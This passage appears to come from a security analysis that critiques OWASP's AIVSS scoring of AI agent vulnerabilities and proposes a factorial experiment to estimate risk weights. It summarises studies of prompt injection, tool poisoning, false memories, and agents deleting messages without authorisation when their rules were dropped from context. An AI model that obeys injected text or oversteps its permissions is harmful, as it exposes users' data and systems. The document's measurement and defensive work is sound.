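The uplift is a fraction of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

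Version 0.5 used a simple average:

AIVSS v0.5 = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

That average could make a dangerous flaw look mild. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 scored 5.8 in an agent with a factor sum of 2.5. Version 0.8 scores the same flaw 9.5, because only the mitigation factor can now lower a score below its CVSS starting point. The new version also replaced the planning factor with one for how far natural language controls the agent.

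*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5 of the formula to score one threat under different arrangements of the agents, keeping its CVSS score at 8.9. Under one arrangement the threat scored 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4.0. The same sum in version 0.8 would give 9.3, so the change of formula alone would move the threat from medium to critical.

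### One flaw in two configurations

Suppose a mail assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 that lets hidden instructions through. In the first configuration, the owner approves every action and the tools are read-only. In the second, the assistant runs unattended and can send mail, delete files and change the company's databases. Both configurations have the same model, session-only memory, partial logs and a fixed account. The last column shows how much each factor adds to the difference in their scores.

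| Factor | Supervised, read-only | Unattended, broad write access | Points of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Control by natural language | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Use of context in decisions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Persistence of memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
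| Multi-agent interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factor sum | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.70 |

The supervised assistant scores 6.2 (medium) and the unattended one 7.9 (high). Autonomy and tools each account for 29% of the difference. The other three factors account for 14% each, and their grades are more debatable. For example, the model is equally unpredictable in both versions, but OWASP's rubric gives a lower grade when strict guardrails limit the consequences. An assessor might count the owner's approval as such a guardrail.

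The difference shrinks as the flaw becomes more severe:

| CVSS score | Supervised | Unattended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.0 (medium) | 6.7 (medium) | 2.7 |
| 5.0 | 6.2 (medium) | 7.9 (high) | 1.7 |
| 6.0 | 7.0 (high) | 8.3 (high) | 1.4 |
| 9.4 | 9.5 (critical) | 9.7 (critical) | 0.2 |

OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. By that rule, these two configurations differ only in the second row. For a critical flaw, the scheme puts a closely supervised reader in the same band as an unattended agent with access to the company's databases.

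Holding the CVSS score constant is also a simplification. OWASP tells assessors to judge damage to connected systems by what the agent can reach through its tools, so read-only tools should lower the CVSS score as well, which means tools count twice. Human approval can also count twice, under autonomy and as a mitigation. If an assessor accepted the owner's approval as strong protection, the supervised assistant's score would fall from 6.2 to 4.2. That 2.1-point drop is larger than the combined effect of all ten factors.

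### Where the weights come from

Experts set the weights at a tenth of the sum for each factor, and OWASP did not estimate them from attacks or losses. It calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation a "provisional anchor" that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. The value reflects a judgement that no protection removes all the risk. But the range from 0.67 to 1.00 is too narrow to represent both a fixed rule that can stop a particular attack completely, as the payment check that Uchibeke tested did, and a tired human approver who may stop almost no attacks.

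OWASP describes the factor scores in version 0.5's worked examples as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking". Because the ranking helped determine these inputs, the examples aren't evidence that the formula produces the right ranking.

For version 0.8, OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 on the relative severity of ten types of agent risk. The average ratings covered only 31% of the possible range. To OWASP, this suggests that the risks are closely connected, which supports using a score with many factors. But disagreement among contributors would also produce a narrow range, since the averages would be almost identical if everyone ranked the risks at random.

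The survey's severity rankings also match the published scores poorly. Contributors put manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but OWASP's example of it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, at 7.1. They put cascading failures near the bottom, but OWASP's example of that risk scores 9.4. The mismatch is weak evidence against the formula, because each example is a single scenario and a milder or harsher one would score differently.

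### Factors that matter only together

A given factor score adds the same amount to the factor sum regardless of how the other factors score. An agent that can move money without approval and scores 0 on everything else has a factor sum of 2. So does a read-only agent that needs approval for every action but has long-term memory and poor logs. If the two have the same CVSS score, they get the same AIVSS score.

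*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether such effects add up. It studied overreach, so there was no attacker. Five models did legitimate work, such as sorting a mailbox, in six simulated settings. The experiment varied whether an unauthorised action, such as deleting messages, was available. It also varied whether the agent could still see the rules against it or was working from a summary of its earlier steps that omitted the rules. Each cell of the table covers 300 runs.

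| | Unauthorised action unavailable | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55% |

Adding the separate effects predicts a rate of 9% when both conditions are present, but the measured rate was 55%. The two zeros were inevitable, since an agent can't take an action that its tools don't offer, but they show why a fixed weight fails. Removing the rules added nothing when the tools didn't offer the action and 46 percentage points when they did, so a fixed weight set to the average of 23 points would be wrong in both cases.

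The third condition in the experiment was pressure to finish the task. When the rules were missing and the action was available, pressure raised the overreach rate by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and lowered it by 7 for MiniMax M2.7. With 30 runs in each group, the decrease could easily be chance. Still, a single weight for pressure would fit these two models badly.

Real incidents also tend to involve several weaknesses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts incidents using OWASP's separate list of ten agent risks. Of the 451 records in that list's scope, 350 (78%) fall under more than one heading, partly because the headings overlap. AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, although OWASP advises assessors to consider combinations when they reassess a system.

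Like the tool counts, AIVSS does not measure who can write to the material an agent reads. Its context factor grades only how broadly the agent uses information about its surroundings. No factor measures the length of the action chain either, though the planning factor in version 0.5 came closest.

### When the score and the attack rate disagree

AIVSS has no factor for the model's resistance to attack, which can matter more than any factor it includes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks against 45 attacks that placed hostile text in tool descriptions, inputs or results. It confirmed data theft by checking whether the stolen data arrived at a server. The attack success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Replacing the first model with the second would multiply the attack success rate by roughly 120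 without changing any of the ten AIVSS factor scores. The CVSS question about complexity might capture some of this difference, but its only answers are low and high.

The score can also move in the wrong direction. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Code, the automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Yet under OWASP's rubric, replacing the person with the reviewer raises autonomy from 0 to 1, which raises the score for the assistant with write access from 7.4 to 7.9 even though the checkpoint is stronger. An assessor could correct this by treating the reviewer as partial mitigation, which would lower the score to 6.6. But then the score depends on how effective the assessor judges the reviewer to be, which is what the owner wanted to find out.

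### A score for setting priorities

A security team with forty findings has to decide which to fix first, and it may have no attack data on any of them. A score can help the team decide even if it isn't a probability. OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, and warns against averaging them.

The threat multiplier makes most sense on this reading. If someone publishes a working exploit for the flaw in the unattended assistant, the flaw's score rises from 6.5 to 7.9. The agent is no easier to exploit, but more people are likely to try, so fixing the flaw becomes more urgent.

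Autonomy can likewise belong in a severity score even if it has little effect on how often failures start. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 types of failure and found every type at both of the autonomy levels it compared. Failures at the two levels differed in their form, how far they spread and whether anyone could undo them. Incident records can't show whether failures were also more frequent at one level than the other.

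A scheme like AIVSS also has a gap to fill, because CVSS can underrate risks specific to agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored agent skills with both CVSS and a measure designed for agents. Two kinds of skill were suspicious because their instructions could lead an agent to leak data or load malicious code while running. Their CVSS scores were only 1.84 and 2.30, so a team that relied on CVSS would have left them until last.

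But a priority score has to separate urgent findings from less urgent ones, and AIVSS does this less well than CVSS in OWASP's ten examples. CVSS rates three critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The examples assume no effective mitigation, so scores for a real set of findings might be more spread out.

Small scoring disagreements can also change a finding's severity band. With a CVSS score of 5.0, a factor sum of 4.0 gives 6.9 (medium) and a sum of 4.5 gives 7.2 (high), so a half-point on one factor can decide which flaw a team fixes first. OWASP's own grading is inconsistent enough for this to matter. Its rubric gives full marks for self-modification to an agent that can generate or run code, but OWASP gives only 0.5 to its example agent, which has tools for both.

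OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, SSVC, for use alongside the scores. A tree can represent combinations of conditions directly. For example, it could mark a finding as urgent only if strangers can write to the agent, the agent can send data out, and nothing checks what it sends.

### Taking the worst dimension

Another way to score an action is to take its worst feature instead of a sum. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, propose

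risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

The three terms measure how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how many other systems it can affect. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. Permanently deleting a public web page might score 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1, for an average of 0.4. The maximum is 1.0, which still reflects that the deletion is permanent despite the two low scores.

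Taking the maximum also discards information. Permanently deleting one public page gets the same 1.0 as permanently deleting a hospital's patient records. Suppose reading private mail scores 0.8 for confidentiality and sending a message scores 0.9 for irreversibility. The riskiest action then scores 0.8 for the read-only mail assistant and only slightly higher, 0.9, for the one with write access. The rule also scores each action separately, so it doesn't account for the danger of reading a secret in one step and sending it in the next.

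Shi, Du and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of this risk number and account for it indirectly, by dividing a trust score by the risk. The trust score is the product of grades for the source of the agent's information, the tool and other conditions. If the ratio is high, the action runs. If it is in the middle, a person decides, and if it is low, the software blocks the action.

In their example, a phone assistant tapped the screen so fast while trying to buy tickets that other companies' fraud systems froze users' accounts. They grade trust at 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and risk at 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.2, well below their threshold of 1.2. At that threshold, any action with a risk above 0.83 would fail even if trust were perfect. The researchers again chose the grades and the threshold themselves, so the problem of choosing weights remains in another form.

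### An experiment that would estimate the weights

The alternative is to run attacks on many configurations and fit a statistical model to the results. Logistic regression is the usual choice for outcomes that either happen or don't. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = model + tools + steps + checkpoint + effort + interactions + scenario

Each term on the right is a number estimated from the trials. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so a term multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, hiding the rules multiplied the odds of overreach by about 12 when the unauthorised action was available. The interaction terms let one setting change the effect of another, which AIVSS's factor sum can't do.

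A factorial design tests every combination of settings. A basic version could look like this:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model | Four models from different developers |
| Tools | 10 or 50, always including the ones the attack needs |
| Steps | Tasks that take about 5 or 25 tool calls |
| Checkpoint | None, or an automated reviewer |
| Attacker's effort | One prepared attack, or up to 10 attempts with revisions |

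This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 configurations. The attacker has to practise on each one separately, or the results could be misleading, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' test of tool lists. The regression excludes configurations that lack a tool the attack needs, because their success rate is always zero.

The wording of the user's request also has to stay the same. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 67% of the time when users left the choice of action most open, 23% for the middle group and 14% when they specified everything. If the longer tasks were also vaguer, an effect of vagueness could look like an effect of length.

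An 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 8% requires about 1,060 trials at each level of a setting, or 2,120 in total. A factorial design can reuse the same trials for every setting. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many trials, or 8,500. Running 150 attack scenarios once in each of the 64 configurations would give 9,600 trials.

Adding scenarios is better than repeating them. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar regression to attacks on chat models and found a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between the people involved. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average had about seven times the odds of success. Using every scenario in every configuration removes much of this variation from the comparisons, but a setting will still affect some scenarios more than others. Doubling the number of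 scenarios to 300 would be a sensible allowance for this, giving 19,200 trials.

Half of those trials allow up to 10 attempts, so the experiment could need about 106,000 agent runs, which would cost $53,000 at an assumed 50 cents per run. Very resistant models would cost much more to study, because detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 trials at each level, more than the whole experiment provides.

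Human attackers and approvers would be harder to include. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so even a large contest may mostly measure the skill of a small share of its participants. To test human approval at checkpoints, researchers could record the approval requests from a sample of trials and show them to people separately.

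Measurements at two levels of a setting can't show whether the relationship is curved, so predicting the attack success rate at 30 tools would require measuring at least a third level. Assuming the curve's shape in advance is risky. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) built a simulator in which attack success rose smoothly with attack strength, but when it tested a small open-weight model at six strengths, the results clearly did not fit that curve.

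A stronger test of the regression would be to fit it to 48 of the 64 configurations and predict the results for the other 16, then repeat this with one entire model left out. Researchers could also calculate each configuration's AIVSS score and check whether attacks succeeded more often against configurations with higher scores. This would show whether AIVSS correctly ranks configurations by exploitability, but testing whether it ranks them by risk would also require data on damage.

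### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have varied the model, tools, steps, checkpoints and attacker's effort together. Ying and colleagues ran a full factorial experiment of 1,200 trials, but without an attacker. Rashidi varied the injection's wording and position, the step limit and the model, but did not test every combination. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) varies the roles, connections and memory of groups of agents as separate factors. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two attack surfaces across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, so it studies models and surfaces rather than an owner's settings.

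Two other studies suggest that interactions between factors would matter a lot. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the software around the model explained 0.5% of the variation in safety test results by itself, while its interaction with the choice of test explained 1.5%. On one test, the same software change lowered safety rates by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, combined a malicious tool with a false memory that the user had already approved it. Without the memory or any warning, agents accepted the tool in 91% of trials. A label telling them to first inspect the tool's code reduced this to 9%, and adding the false memory raised it to 62%. The label could override the memory in GLM, but the memory overrode the label in DeepSeek and MiniMax. Weights estimated on one of these models would therefore be wrong for another, and an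 owner who changed models would have to rerun at least part of the experiment.
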